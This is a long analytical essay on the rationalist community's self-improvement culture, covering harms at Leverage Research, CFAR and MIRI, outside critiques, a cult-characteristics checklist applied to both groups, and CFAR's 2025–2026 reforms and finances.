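Journalists first encountered the self-improvement norm as guests at CFAR's workshops, where it was mildest. Sam Frank, an editor at the magazine *Triple Canopy*, attended one in Berkeley in July 2013 and wrote about it in *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015). He was a democratic socialist who had spent part of a night in a police cell during the Occupy Wall Street protests, and he was curious about people in Silicon Valley who wanted to remake the world by other means. His interest began when he met Michael Vassar at a conference about "cybernetic immortality".

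Classes took about six hours a day, and conversations went on late into the night. A student from Germany put humanity's chance of getting through another century without an "intelligence explosion" at about 30%, but he had come to stop procrastinating. On the last afternoon, Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, wept as he spoke of all the people in history who had wondered how their minds worked and had no science to help them.

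Frank saw how glad people were to meet others like themselves after years of isolation. He also found CFAR "insular, overhygienic, and witheringly focused on productivity". Politics upset almost everyone, so discussions soon returned to philosophy and mathematics. His roommate, a scientist at Google, called the other guests the nicest people you could meet, then wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all.

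Geoff Anders of Leverage taught the class on goal factoring. He left early on the Saturday to supervise an experiment in which his colleagues slept for three hours a night and took three twenty-minute naps a day. Frank reported that Anders already slept this way and worked 105 hours a week, which would leave him about five hours a day for everything except work and sleep. A panel of sleep researchers led by Matthew Weaver (2021) later reviewed such schedules and found no good evidence of benefit and some evidence of harm to mood and performance.

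Frank also read Leverage's public plan, which had nearly 300 steps. In one of them, more than 2,000 benevolent people would "seek enough power to be able to stably guide the world". This is weak support for the anonymous critic's claim that Leverage hoped to take over a government, because a step in a plan that long may never have affected anyone's work. A former employee denied the claim.

Jennifer Kahn visited a CFAR workshop for the *New York Times Magazine* and published *The Happiness Code* in January 2016. She compared CFAR with the self-help industry, which usually promises big changes for little effort. CFAR differed by taking an interest in science and expecting people to practise a lot, but she found its promise of a better self familiar.

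Expensive self-help is a fair description of what Frank and Kahn saw. Most attendees came with ordinary problems, and CFAR's own study later found the kind of benefits that readers of self-help books hope for. But both journalists stayed only a few days, so they could not see what CFAR expected of its staff. Frank's article is also more travelogue than assessment, as one LessWrong reader remarked.

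### Religion and the human potential movement

Tara Isabella Burton, who writes about new forms of religion, thought people wanted something larger than self-help. For her 2023 New Atlantis article *Rational Magic*, she interviewed people who had grown disillusioned with rationalism or effective altruism. Several had joined postrationalism, a loose online scene whose members take up meditation, ritual and tarot. Burton had also attended a rationalist winter solstice ceremony in New York, where people put out candles to represent the end of superstition and then thought about death in the dark.

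One of her interviewees, Tyler Alterman, had been through Leverage's bodywork and had also worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He told her that he had put aside his personal desires because he thought clear thinking and saving lives required it. He had chosen potential friends partly for how useful they would be as allies against existential risk. He compared the result to a vitamin deficiency. He eventually found that he needed what he had given up, but only after depression and a stomach illness had left him unable to work for a few years.

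Burton concluded that rationalists and postrationalists share a faith in human potential that borders on a wish to become gods. She quoted Yudkowsky's version of Harry Potter, who wants to discover the laws of magic and become a god. A fictional character's ambition is weak evidence about an organisation that taught practical habits, such as how to stop losing keys, and people who left because they missed something spiritual will tend to describe what they left in spiritual terms. The comparison with religion helps explain why people joined, since the community offered them a purpose, friends and a story about the end of the world. It doesn't explain why some groups harmed their members, since most religious congregations don't harm theirs.

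Religions also have long experience of people who cannot stop examining themselves. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits, described in his *Autobiography* how he kept confessing the same old sins in 1522 and never felt he had finished. His confessor told him to confess nothing from his past unless it was very clear, which didn't help because all of it seemed very clear to him. A Catholic is supposed to accept the priest's absolution and leave, but nobody at MIRI or CFAR had the authority to tell a colleague that their mind was now good enough.

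The human potential movement is a closer relative. It grew up in California in the 1960s around the Esalen Institute, a retreat at Big Sur where people tried encounter groups, bodywork and meditation. In his history *Esalen* (2007), Jeffrey Kripal called what they practised a "religion of no religion". Burton similarly compared the postrationalists to the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for a mixture of hippie mysticism and relentless self-development.

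Synanon, whose history Rod Janzen tells in *The Rise and Fall of Synanon* (2001), shows how badly such a group can go wrong. It began in 1958 as a treatment programme for drug addicts, who criticised one another harshly in long sessions called "the Game". People who had never been addicts later joined to develop themselves. By the late 1970s its founder was telling couples to separate, and in 1978 members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of a lawyer who had won a case against the group. Nothing at Leverage came close to this, but Synanon also shows that a Californian group can become absorbed in its members' faults without any theory about AI.

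### Brennan's interviews

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, animal welfare researcher and science fiction writer, studied why the rationalist community had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. For the study, which Asterisk published in August 2025, Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, including Leverage, the circle around Ziz LaSota, and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader has been accused of rape. Brennan also talked to people who remembered the community's early years.

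The interviewees included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These ties probably made people more honest, but Brennan heard from only one social circle and had reasons to be gentle with its members.

Academics who study abusive groups often treat the groups' beliefs as less important than threats, isolation and lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees stressed that in their case the beliefs had done the damage. At Leverage, for example, belief reporting gave people a simple picture of their own minds, which they then tried to live by. Someone who said "I don't love my partner" during a belief report might end the relationship over a passing irritation.

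Brennan's most revealing question was what people did all day. Members of the troubled groups remembered talking about psychology and about each other. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed that you meant to let your comrades down. By contrast, one former resident of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, had learned to drive and found a first programming job. Another had written posts for LessWrong, "once scrambled like thirty eggs in a wok" and helped someone immigrate.

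Brennan concluded from these answers that groups did better when they had to deal with the outside world, and worse when they spent their time on members' minds and feelings. Inside Leverage, too, a team that helped start a cryptocurrency, Reserve, worked fairly normally, while other members regarded the teams that debugged one another for ten hours at a time as "cultier". Brennan heard that no single person was to blame in those teams. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself lie awake with panic attacks caused by her own sessions.

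Benton House is a useful comparison because its residents also believed that the future depended on them. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and out of work. He recalled getting out of bed because the "lightcone", rationalist jargon for the entire future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. He thinks that people burn out if they live like that for too long, but it helped him at the time. His housemates steered his idealism towards skills in which he could soon see his own progress, as a person learning to drive can.

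The comparison between teams at Leverage is the best evidence for Brennan's conclusion, because the teams had the same founder and much the same funding, but people were not assigned to them at random. Leverage was reluctant to fire anyone and moved people who fitted badly from one group to another, so those already in difficulty may have ended up together. Causation could also run the other way, since people who have fallen out spend a lot of time talking about it.

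Black Lotus partly contradicts the rule. Its members built things in the desert, and one, after years in a dead-end job, discovered that he could lead a dozen people through sixteen-hour days, but the group's leader still mistreated people. He had persuaded some members that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so curing him was the best use of their time and money. Brennan's interviewees blamed consequentialism, the view that only results make actions right, for making such arguments persuasive. The self-improvement norm relies on the same reasoning, but applies it to people's own minds instead of their leader's.

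MIRI also had a goal outside itself, but its researchers had no quick way to tell whether they were getting closer to it. Brennan advised people to choose work with "some external gauge" of success. Researchers can check whether a proof is correct, but a correct proof might still do nothing to make AI safe.

CFAR seems to be an exception, since it worked on psychology and had a milder record than Leverage. According to Brennan, this was because CFAR mostly tested techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped any technique that did not seem to leave workshop participants happier or better off. This explains well why few guests came to harm, but it fits the staff less well. Such testing had become less common by 2014, and Anna Salamon later admitted that CFAR had pushed at least three employees into a lot of debugging.

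Brennan also explained why people with no research job kept working on themselves. Many rationalists want to prevent human extinction but lack the skills for AI research or policy work. Those who blame their depression, trauma or procrastination will "do anything to fix it", and self-improvement replaces the work it was supposed to prepare them for. Brennan therefore wanted the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people without one as if their lives were pointless. Brennan advised individuals to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to be wary of any group whose main activity is long, stressful conversations about its own members.

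### Critics from outside

Ellen Huet brought Jessica Taylor's story to a much larger audience in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in March 2023. She described rationalists around MIRI and CFAR who questioned one another aggressively at parties in the name of debugging, and who took psychedelics to break out of their mental habits. The questioning she described is much harsher than the debugging CFAR taught at its workshops, but both may have happened, because nobody supervised how people used the technique outside them.

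Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, retold Taylor's story two and a half years later and, in *The Rationality Trap* (2025), questioned whether people from such a community deserve to be believed about AI. Their mental health has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But if people accepted a forecast because doubting it looked arrogant, as Taylor said of her own circle, the number of insiders who believed it is weaker evidence than it appears.

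David Z. Morris, a historian of technology who investigates fraud, included Leverage in *Stealing the Future*, his book mainly about the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, relying on Zoe Curzi's account. When Laurenson's history came out in July 2026, Morris dismissed it as "paid propaganda" because of her grant, but cited her reporting on injured members as evidence against Leverage. He called Anders a man who had sold himself as a cult leader, and thought breakdowns had been more common there than breakthroughs, though nobody has counted either.

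Morris's more original argument is political. A theory that traces people's troubles to their own mistaken beliefs leaves out money, housing and power, and Morris thinks this is why billionaires liked it. The criticism of the theory fits Leverage well, since charting would not have helped a member whose visa depended on staying there. Morris offers little evidence for his claim about the donors' motives. That claim also can't explain the norm elsewhere, because people were reading Yudkowsky's essays about becoming stronger before Leverage existed.

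Rusty Foster, who writes the newsletter Today in Tabs, described Leverage mainly as a badly run workplace. He thought Anders discarded existing knowledge about organisations, workplace safety, science and psychology, and ended up with a chaotic and abusive place that discovered nothing. Foster joked that charting is just concept mapping, which schools teach to eight-year-olds. The diagrams are similar, but in charting a colleague also tested whether the person sincerely believed what was in each box. Foster also wrote that, going by Laurenson's account, nobody seemed to have suffered permanent harm, although she reported that James Dama still could not drive because of panic attacks.

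Calling Leverage a bad workplace is useful because employers already know how to avoid most of what Foster objected to. They can keep managers out of employees' therapy and let people live away from work. But people usually stay at a bad company for the money, and Leverage paid badly. Several of its members stayed because they cared about each other and the mission.

### What scholars have studied

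Academics have mostly studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities support one another and combine moral convictions with factual claims. They imagined a computer science student who joins a reading group, chooses a career through it, and then realises that the same community is influencing companies and governments.

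The study is only indirect evidence about the norm because the four activities do not include workshops, debugging or life inside MIRI. It suggests how a person's private life can come to serve the cause before any employer asks for this. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), calls the study an ethnography and highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check their claims. Such a rule would test researchers' work rather than their character, whereas people at MIRI had looked for their advantage in how sincerely they were trying.

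Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members still often live with, date and befriend one another, and whose funders belong to the same circle. One of those funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told its reporter that academics used to distrust the field as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is easier to hire people he already knows. But an employee who falls out with a friend may then also lose a reference.

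No scholar seems to have published fieldwork on the self-improvement norm itself. The closest work is informal, such as *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of interviews from the Berkeley community that includes accounts of people censoring themselves socially and at work. Its author did not know how representative these accounts were.

### A checklist for high-demand groups

Many of these writers use the word "cult", which has no generally accepted definition, as *What Counselors Should Know About Cultic Dynamics* (2019), from the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), points out. In *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (2015), the psychologist Michael Langone, then ICSA's director, listed fifteen patterns common in such groups and warned readers not to use the list as a "cult scale". The sociologist Janja Lalich added in a 2025 version that groups lie on a continuum of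 control, with effects ranging from fairly benign to dangerous.

The table applies the list to Leverage, mainly its psychology teams from 2017 to 2019, and to CFAR's staff. "Partly" means the pattern affected only some people, or that witnesses disagree.

| Pattern | Leverage | CFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Unquestioning commitment to a leader | Partly: many members revered Anders, by a critic's account, but one employee felt no pressure to | No: staff openly disagreed with Salamon |
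| Leaders discourage or punish dissent | Yes: Anders rebuked Emily Crotteau after she urged caution | Partly: refusing a technique could look dishonest, by one disputed account |
| Excessive mind-altering practices that suppress doubt | Partly: sessions were long and intense, but nobody has shown that they suppressed doubt | No: circling was compulsory for a time, but not extreme |
| Leaders dictate how to think, act and feel | Partly: trainers worked on people's beliefs, but members ran many of their own projects | Partly: at least three staff had to accept a lot of debugging |
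| A special status or mission to save humanity | Yes: four men held the title "master" | Yes: it aimed to help the few people working on existential risk |
| Us against them | Yes: Anders admitted that the group had shut out the wider society | No: it taught strangers and debated its mission in public |
| A leader who answers to nobody | Partly: there were funders and a board, but Anders investigated his own organisation | No: a major funder publicly criticised its progress |
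| The ends justify the means | Partly: bodywork went on after members had listed its harms | Partly: staff sometimes caused great hardship, by Salamon's account |
| Leaders use shame or guilt | Partly: Crotteau says Anders made her caution seem like a misdeed | No: little direct evidence |
| Members must cut ties with friends and family | Partly: one subgroup asked Tee Barnett to drop a friend | No: Duncan Sabien grew closer to his family |
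| Preoccupied with recruiting | Partly: it kept hiring during the crisis of 2018 | Yes: many donors gave because it recruited for MIRI |
| Preoccupied with money | Partly: Anders promised ten "masters" to a possible investor | No: no more than other charities |
| Members give an inordinate amount of time | Yes: some debugging sessions lasted ten hours | Yes: many staff worked sixty hours a week or more |
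| Members live or socialise only with one another | Yes: perhaps half lived in the building, and many dated colleagues | Partly: staff shared a social circle but could keep outside friends |
| Members see no life outside and fear leaving | Partly: some felt helpless after they left | No: former staff criticised it under their own names |

Leverage clearly matches five of the fifteen patterns and partly matches the other ten. CFAR clearly matches three and partly matches four. Another person might judge several of these matches differently, and matches are easier to find for Leverage because Laurenson investigated it so thoroughly, but the difference is too large for a few changes to remove. "High-demand group" is a fair name for Leverage's psychology teams. The case for applying it to CFAR is weak, because the three patterns CFAR clearly matches also describe an election campaign, where people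 work very long hours to recruit others to a cause they think the country's future depends on.

Langone's fifteen patterns don't include an employer who expects staff to change their personalities, or a trainer who is both colleague and therapist. An organisation could therefore push the self-improvement norm hard and still match few of them. The list also best fits groups with a dominant leader, whereas Brennan heard that much of the harm at Leverage arose among equals.

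Sociologists of religion often doubt that intensive groups overpower people. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker followed people who attended London workshops run by the Unification Church, which newspapers were accusing of brainwashing. About nine in ten did not become members. Most of CFAR's guests, including Kahn and Frank, likewise returned to their ordinary lives.

### What the community replied

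Rationalists had heard many of these criticisms before. In April 2017 Scott Alexander made fun of the standard ones in the Slate Star Codex post *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. His imaginary critic complains that rationalists think they can reach the right answer to everything just by thinking, without expertise or trial and error. Alexander replied that the community knew about these dangers and had been trying to avoid them for years, though he expected that it was making new mistakes.

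That was true of many rationalists, but it did not protect everyone. Leverage was already experimenting with bodywork that spring, and Taylor's breakdown came six months later. According to Today in Tabs, Leverage's members had watched a video called *How to Start a Cult*. Knowing the warning signs may give people false confidence if nobody is responsible for acting on them.

When Curzi's account of Leverage appeared in 2021, the writer Aella argued that established rationalist communities had excellent norms against what it described, and that trouble came from a strong leader combined with an isolated subgroup and new norms. Taylor quoted this in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* and called it definitely false, because she had seen most of the same problems around MIRI and CFAR. She reported, for example, that Salamon had once objected to Vassar causing someone at MIRI to "downvote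 Eliezer in his head". Taylor took Salamon to mean that people should agree on a leader. Years later, Salamon said she had worried about bias because Vassar was encouraging only downvotes.

Another member of the community proposed an explanation that does not require a bad leader. People in a group with a demanding ideal compete to show their devotion to it. Those who find this excessive leave, so the average member becomes more extreme, and the competition starts again from there. If this is right, self-improvement is an especially risky ideal to compete over, because people can always find more to improve in themselves.

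Taylor, one of the community's harshest critics, also rejected the word "cult". She thought it made Leverage look much worse than a normal company could be, when normal companies often harm their employees too. She had read *Moral Mazes* (1988), in which the sociologist Robert Jackall described how corporate managers learn to put pleasing their superiors ahead of their own judgement, and had talked to people who had worked in such places. In *Occupational Infohazards* she wrote that either her problems at MIRI and CFAR were no worse than what professionals usually face, or those organisations were significantly worse for people's mental health than companies like Google.

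The evidence about MIRI favours the second answer, at least for the most serious harm, because the number of psychotic breaks Taylor reported among its staff is hard to explain by chance. Her point is stronger for the less dramatic harms, since overwork, fear of speaking up and managers who treat disagreement as a personal fault are common in workplaces that have nothing to do with existential risk.

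One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Reporters are more likely to write about an abusive boss who believes in contagious demons than about one who doesn't. Brennan took the suggestion seriously but could not test it without a count of abusive groups in comparable communities.

People were already worried that MIRI was a "cult" when Taylor joined in 2015, but the label did not help her when she was deciding whether to join. She wondered only whether MIRI's unusual ideas were reasonable, decided that they were, and took the job.

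## 2020–2026: What CFAR and others changed

Anna Salamon began to doubt CFAR's methods before the pandemic halted its workshops. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, published in January, Salamon (2020) distinguished two kinds of tinkering and wished she had understood the difference when she helped to found CFAR. A child who whittles a stick learns how wood behaves, so the tinkering reveals reality. Tinkering masks reality when, for example, a tutor learns which cues get pupils to say they understand. The tutor feels successful and the pupils feel clever, but nobody notices that the pupils still can't do the sums. People can do this to one another without intending to.

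Salamon had spent years working out how people could avoid dismissing an idea merely because it sounds absurd, count evidence that others wouldn't accept, and let a new belief change the rest of their thinking. Someone who took AI risk seriously in 2012 needed all of these habits. But ordinary resistance to strange ideas also protects people, and tinkering with it can disable part of that protection. The distinction is hard to use because people can't easily tell when they have stopped noticing something. One reader couldn't see what the habits on Salamon's list were supposed to mask, and Salamon admitted that she wasn't satisfied with the terms either.

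People had also told Salamon that they were putting parts of ordinary life on hold because AI was an emergency. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Salamon, 2022) looked for principles that would help them do this sanely. The first, in the version released by the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), was that the time-scale matters. Someone driving an injured friend to hospital can go without a night's sleep, but nobody can go without sleep for ten years. She related the essay to the idea that people notice subtle things only when they have slack, meaning spare time and attention. Researchers who don't yet know how to solve their problem depend on this kind of noticing, so a permanent emergency could make them worse at their work.

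### The account of December 2025

Apart from four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, CFAR did little in public until mid-2025. That December it published a series of posts on how its views had changed. In the main post, *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon wrote of the old workshops, "I was scared about AI risk, all the time."

She had tried to put the fear aside and take an interest in the guests, but she was also there to make progress on AI risk. The guests who seemed most worth her attention were good at mathematics or computing and thought rather like MIRI's researchers, followed by those who might donate or organise other alumni. She was too tired to care much about guests who were good at making things or had research habits that CFAR lacked. She thinks that she and other leaders also taught the alumni to judge one another by the same narrow standards.

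Many guests came so that CFAR could make them more rational and therefore more useful to effective altruism, and CFAR often wanted them for the same reason. Salamon now objects that this was doing something "to" people. She also thinks CFAR claimed more authority than it had earned. She would panic when someone criticised CFAR in public, because she expected the criticism to demoralise her staff. One way she dealt with this was to withhold information so that outsiders couldn't criticise CFAR's plans.

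She compares the staff, many of whom worked sixty hours a week or more, to a travelling band. They had to keep doing emotionally intense work while exhausted, and this did lasting harm to many of them and their working relationships. She still likes CFAR's techniques when a person uses them freely, but not when someone uses them to "help" a colleague work harder on a project the helper has a stake in. This explains how debugging could go wrong even between people who liked each other.

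Salamon says Michael Vassar played a considerable part in her change of mind in 2020. She would not want him at an introductory workshop but might invite him to an alumni reunion.

Her admissions about the past are credible because they don't flatter her, but her claim that CFAR has fixed these faults needs separate evidence. She is raising money for the reformed organisation, which gives her an incentive to believe the reforms have worked.

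### The new rules

Salamon's central rule is that nobody should make large sacrifices for CFAR unless they can see for themselves what good it does. She explains this with chess. A player who chooses her own moves finds out from her opponent what was wrong with her reasoning. She learns less from playing moves a friend recommends, because the reasoning isn't hers. An employee who works sixty hours a week because a colleague says it will help with AI is in a similar position, and may have to wait years to find out whether the colleague was right.

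She also fears that guests who get used to letting instructors decide what they should do with their minds may later defer to somebody worse. She wrote that she was speaking from experience.

| What went wrong, by Salamon's account | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Full-time instructors had very hard times, and some depended on CFAR for both income and purpose | All instructors work very part-time |
| People gave up some of their well-being because it would help with AI "somehow" | Staff and volunteers should be no worse off for taking part, even in the short run |
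| Guests deferred to instructors who seemed to know the answers | Guests run small experiments and keep what visibly helps them |
| Instructors tried to change people without listening to them | Instructors take as much trouble to hear a guest as to influence one |
| Salamon hid CFAR's workings from critics | CFAR publishes its finances and unsolved problems, and she reviews its principles every three months |
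| Staff found it hard to ask whether CFAR should shut down | CFAR stays able to close within a few months, and will close if it can't keep to the central rule |

Part-time work is the most reliable of these changes because it doesn't depend on anyone's self-knowledge. An instructor who earns a few hours' pay a week from CFAR can refuse to be debugged and lose very little. Salamon says Yudkowsky recommended part-time teaching before she did, and that she didn't believe him.

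Guests will find it harder to judge techniques by visible results. They can see whether they now answer their email, but not whether their opinions about AI have become more accurate. CFAR used to judge a technique by whether it led to truer beliefs and helped people reach their stated goals. Salamon has kept the first test but replaced the second with attention to pride, morale and people's sense of being whole. She thinks the old test pushed people towards burnout, which may be true, but an outsider can check whether someone reached a goal much more easily than whether they feel whole.

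The rules do not remove every risk. CFAR accepts that people will sometimes try things that hurt them, provided it learns from this and doesn't come to depend on it. Salamon says safety is not CFAR's highest priority.

CFAR no longer plans its work backwards from what would help with AI. Salamon wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety" and promised a separate post about them. One former guest had another reason to welcome the change, because a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, which they now consider a bad result.

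### The workshops since 2025

CFAR tried out its ideas at a summer camp in June 2025, where it promised to try not to let its "rationality practices" trample on people as organic wholes. Its first full workshop in three years ran from 5 to 9 November in California and kept the old format, with about a dozen staff and volunteers and roughly eight hours of classes a day.

Guests still made a bugs list, wrote trigger-action plans and consulted their inner simulators. A third of the programme was new, and most of that third was about "who-ness". *More details on CFAR's new workshops* gives no exact definition of the term but lists several near-synonyms, including pride, spark and authorship. In one example, a phone call cuts short a game of Go. By then the player has built up hopes, fears and questions about the position, with a mood of their own, and it is sad to lose them before they have come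 to anything. CFAR thinks much useful work depends on the energy that such absorption gives people.

Some classes covered pride, making friends and noticing what one's oddest overreactions have in common. Preston Greene, a former philosophy professor, taught a class on question substitution, the habit of answering an easy question in place of a hard one. Guests judged one another, wrote down which easy questions they had used, and then talked to the people they had judged. This is one of the few exercises in which guests can find out within minutes that they were wrong.

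CFAR dropped internal double crux from its ordinary workshops shortly before 2020, and Salamon now thinks the technique often does harm. Scott Garrabrant, by contrast, had credited it with helping his research at MIRI. No trial supports either opinion, so the reversal mainly shows how confidently CFAR could use a technique it hadn't tested.

As evidence that the November workshop went better, Salamon says that she felt relaxed around the guests and that the instructors enjoyed reading the exit surveys. More guests than usual remarked on how friendly rationalists are. Guests gave their highest ratings to Questing, in which one person worked on anything they liked for about ten minutes while a partner helped as directed, then the two swapped roles. Similar exercises had left many earlier guests feeling hurried or attacked.

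The instructor Jack Carroll reported liking the participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war". Carroll later called this an exaggeration, but described once hiding as much as possible between classes, under pressure to represent CFAR and its skills. Carroll also reported becoming less socially anxious since then, which might explain some of the difference.

These signs are encouraging, but they come from people who wanted to see them. Salamon marked the problem of doing things "to" people as apparently solved after one small pilot and one full workshop. She has also said that past workshops probably did subtle damage to some guests' skills and outlook that neither the guests nor the staff could easily detect, and an exit survey can't detect such damage either.

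An Australian who attended the next workshop, in Austin in January 2026, gave a more detached report in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*. The attendee saved at least twenty hours on a research problem by talking to instructors during Questing. They called this professional advice that they could probably have found elsewhere, but doubted they would have raised the problem in a less trusting setting. They found some of the more theoretical classes too hard to follow. Counting a day of flights, they thought the trip might still not have been worth it.

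The same guest had decided to attend after estimating the value of better thinking over a lifetime, and said the numbers in such a calculation "get silly very quickly". Guests may still reason this way even if CFAR stops making the argument.

### Whether the rules can pay for themselves

Salamon no longer asks for money on the grounds that CFAR helps with AI risk or makes effective altruists more effective, and she admits she has no proven way to replace what those appeals brought in.

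The November workshop lost about $28,400. If 25 people came, each would have had to pay about $1,100 more to cover the loss. Fees now range from $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, and CFAR calculates that a workshop with 25 guests paying full price would make a profit. It expected four workshops in 2026 to lose about $130,600 in total. Administration, new classes and upkeep of its Bodega Bay venue brought the year's likely shortfall to between $250,000 and $280,000.

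Donors had covered a gap of that size in 2025, when CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor. The fund also pays for a lot of work on AI risk, so CFAR still depends partly on its old circle of donors, even though it promises them less. Its appeal that winter fell short of the goal. After the Austin workshop, it scheduled the next one for 30 September to 4 October, putting it at about half the pace it had planned for 2026.

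CFAR's income under the new rules doesn't yet cover its costs. Salamon says she would close CFAR rather than return to the old way of raising money. She could also sell the venue to keep CFAR running for a few years. That option makes it easier to resist a donor's demands, but it also means CFAR could survive even if few people wanted its workshops.

### The case against restarting

Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook, told readers of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going to the workshops. He thought guests were vulnerable because they spend days away from home questioning their goals and habits under instructors of higher status. He wrote that some staff had not reliably put guests' interests first and had often kept their other aims to themselves. He had had no contact with CFAR since leaving, but several of the same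 people were still there, and he doubted they would take proper care of guests.

Sabien thought that more than 95% of guests had been fine. If the same rate applied to CFAR's 1,900 participants, up to about 95 people would not have been. He gave no examples, citing constraints he said he would have preferred not to have. A reader complained that the charge was too vague for CFAR ever to answer and would hang over it forever.

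Salamon denied this, saying she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told guests when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She thought CFAR had erred in how it shaped the beliefs of a whole community, but had treated individual guests decently.

A former colleague who supported her described the workshops on AI risk that MIRI and CFAR ran for computer scientists, which were openly part of MIRI's hiring process. About a quarter of the programme was circling. Staff had deep personal conversations with candidates, tried to help them with inner conflicts, and later met and decided fairly quickly whom to reject. The colleague found this uncomfortable at times but knew of nobody whom the staff had exploited or treated badly. The candidates knew why they were there, but the person listening to their troubles was also judging whether to hire them, a conflict of roles that the psychologists'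 code is meant to prevent.

Sabien also distrusted the reforms. He thought people who fix each failure but keep finding new ways to fail at the same thing deserve little trust the next time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a summer fellow in 2015, said CFAR had helped him and many others but had not treated newcomers as authors of the group's story. He compared this to whack-a-mole, with one patch after another missing the underlying problem. When CFAR advertised its free workshops in 2022, a critic asked what safeguards it had adopted after its earlier mistakes, and an organiser replied that it had already changed a good deal.

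Salamon answers that the problem took her five years, that she tested her ideas in smaller groups, and that she may still give up. That is more than CFAR offered before, but she is the main judge of whether the repairs have worked. An outsider who interviewed every guest six months later would provide better evidence, especially about the few whom Sabien had in mind.

### Who may come and who may teach

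CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to consult their psychiatrist first. It also asks guests not to bring cannabis. Salamon knew of two people, out of about 1,800, who had a manic or psychotic episode at a workshop or shortly afterwards. Both may have had a milder episode before, and one had taken cannabis from another guest. She also knew of one person who fell ill after CFAR accepted them but before they came.

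At the rate Simon and colleagues found in health records, 1,800 young adults would have about 0.13 first episodes of psychosis a month (1,800 × 86/100,000 ÷ 12). The comparison is rough, because Salamon also counted mania and may not have heard of every case, but it suggests the warning is sensible.

A reader, Adele, thought a warning was not enough. Rationality training is supposed to make people better at telling what is real, so in Adele's view a good workshop ought to help people prone to psychosis. Another reader compared the techniques to Linux, which lets experts do more with their computers but gives beginners new ways to break them, and thought rationalists had often attempted something superhuman before mastering the basics.

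Salamon also announced that CFAR might bring back Valentine Smith, one of its founders. Seven years earlier, CFAR had said publicly that he would have no further staff or volunteer role, though he could remain among its alumni. Salamon and others had worked closely with him for two years at a spin-off organisation and found it "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". She valued his memory of CFAR's early failures but thought his manner was more charismatic than CFAR now wants.

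She deserves credit for announcing this before asking for money. But she didn't restate why CFAR had excluded him, and a reader who checked the earlier notice she cited found that it doesn't name him. Prospective guests therefore have to rely mostly on the judgement of Smith's friends and colleagues.

### Training with answers to check

One reader asked why a reformed CFAR was still running retreats instead of teaching weekly courses or running experiments with clear measurements. The reply was that guests need about two days to settle in, and they get tired after five. CFAR is also trying to create a setting where people think well together, and individual training is only part of that.

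In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, proposed building the training around tasks that soon show people whether they have thought well. In one exercise, people work on a puzzle from Lewis Carroll Epstein's book *Thinking Physics* until they are 95% sure of the answer, look it up, and then ask how they could have got there faster. Someone who gets three out of ten wrong has almost certainly been stopping too soon, because a person who was right 95% of the time would do that badly in only about one set of ten in ninety. In another exercise, people plan the whole solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move, and then note everything that surprises them.

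Arnold's students can check their answers to physics puzzles, so an instructor's charm can't mislead them about whether they got one right. CFAR's guests have no such check when they judge how much a conversation has helped them. But the puzzles have known answers, and experiments on transfer give little reason to expect that people who improve at puzzles will improve at problems nobody has solved. Arnold can find out quickly whether his training fails to make people better at the puzzles, but not whether it helps anyone make AI safe.

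Research programmes avoid much of this difficulty by having people practise on the research itself. MATS, one of the largest, places each trainee with an established AI safety researcher for several months. AI Safety Camp says its participants have produced new research and found jobs in the field. In early 2026, MIRI was advertising a paid eight-week fellowship in technical AI governance.

A mentor can criticise a trainee's experiment without discussing the trainee's childhood, and other researchers can check the result. These programmes also choose people carefully, as Yudkowsky had wanted to do in the early 2000s. A fellow writes in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that the ERA:AI fellowship accepts fewer than 1% of applicants. People selected so strictly would probably have done well anyway, so their later success is weak evidence of how much a programme taught them.

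Some people still want deeper psychological change. A reader called Richard told Salamon that emotional blocks are the main reason people make bad decisions, and hoped that somebody would "solve psychology". He said this used to be Leverage's job but had become "kinda complicated". His list of promising workshops included the Luminous Awareness Institute, the school that had introduced Leverage's members to energy healing. Salamon declined, saying she no longer wanted to treat people as things to solve and preferred to befriend them and build things with them.

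### Less time, and help from AI

Shorter AI timelines weaken the case for long personal projects much more than the case for brief training. If a week-long workshop makes someone 2% more productive, they make up the lost week of work in about fifty weeks, so even someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers within five years could reasonably attend one.

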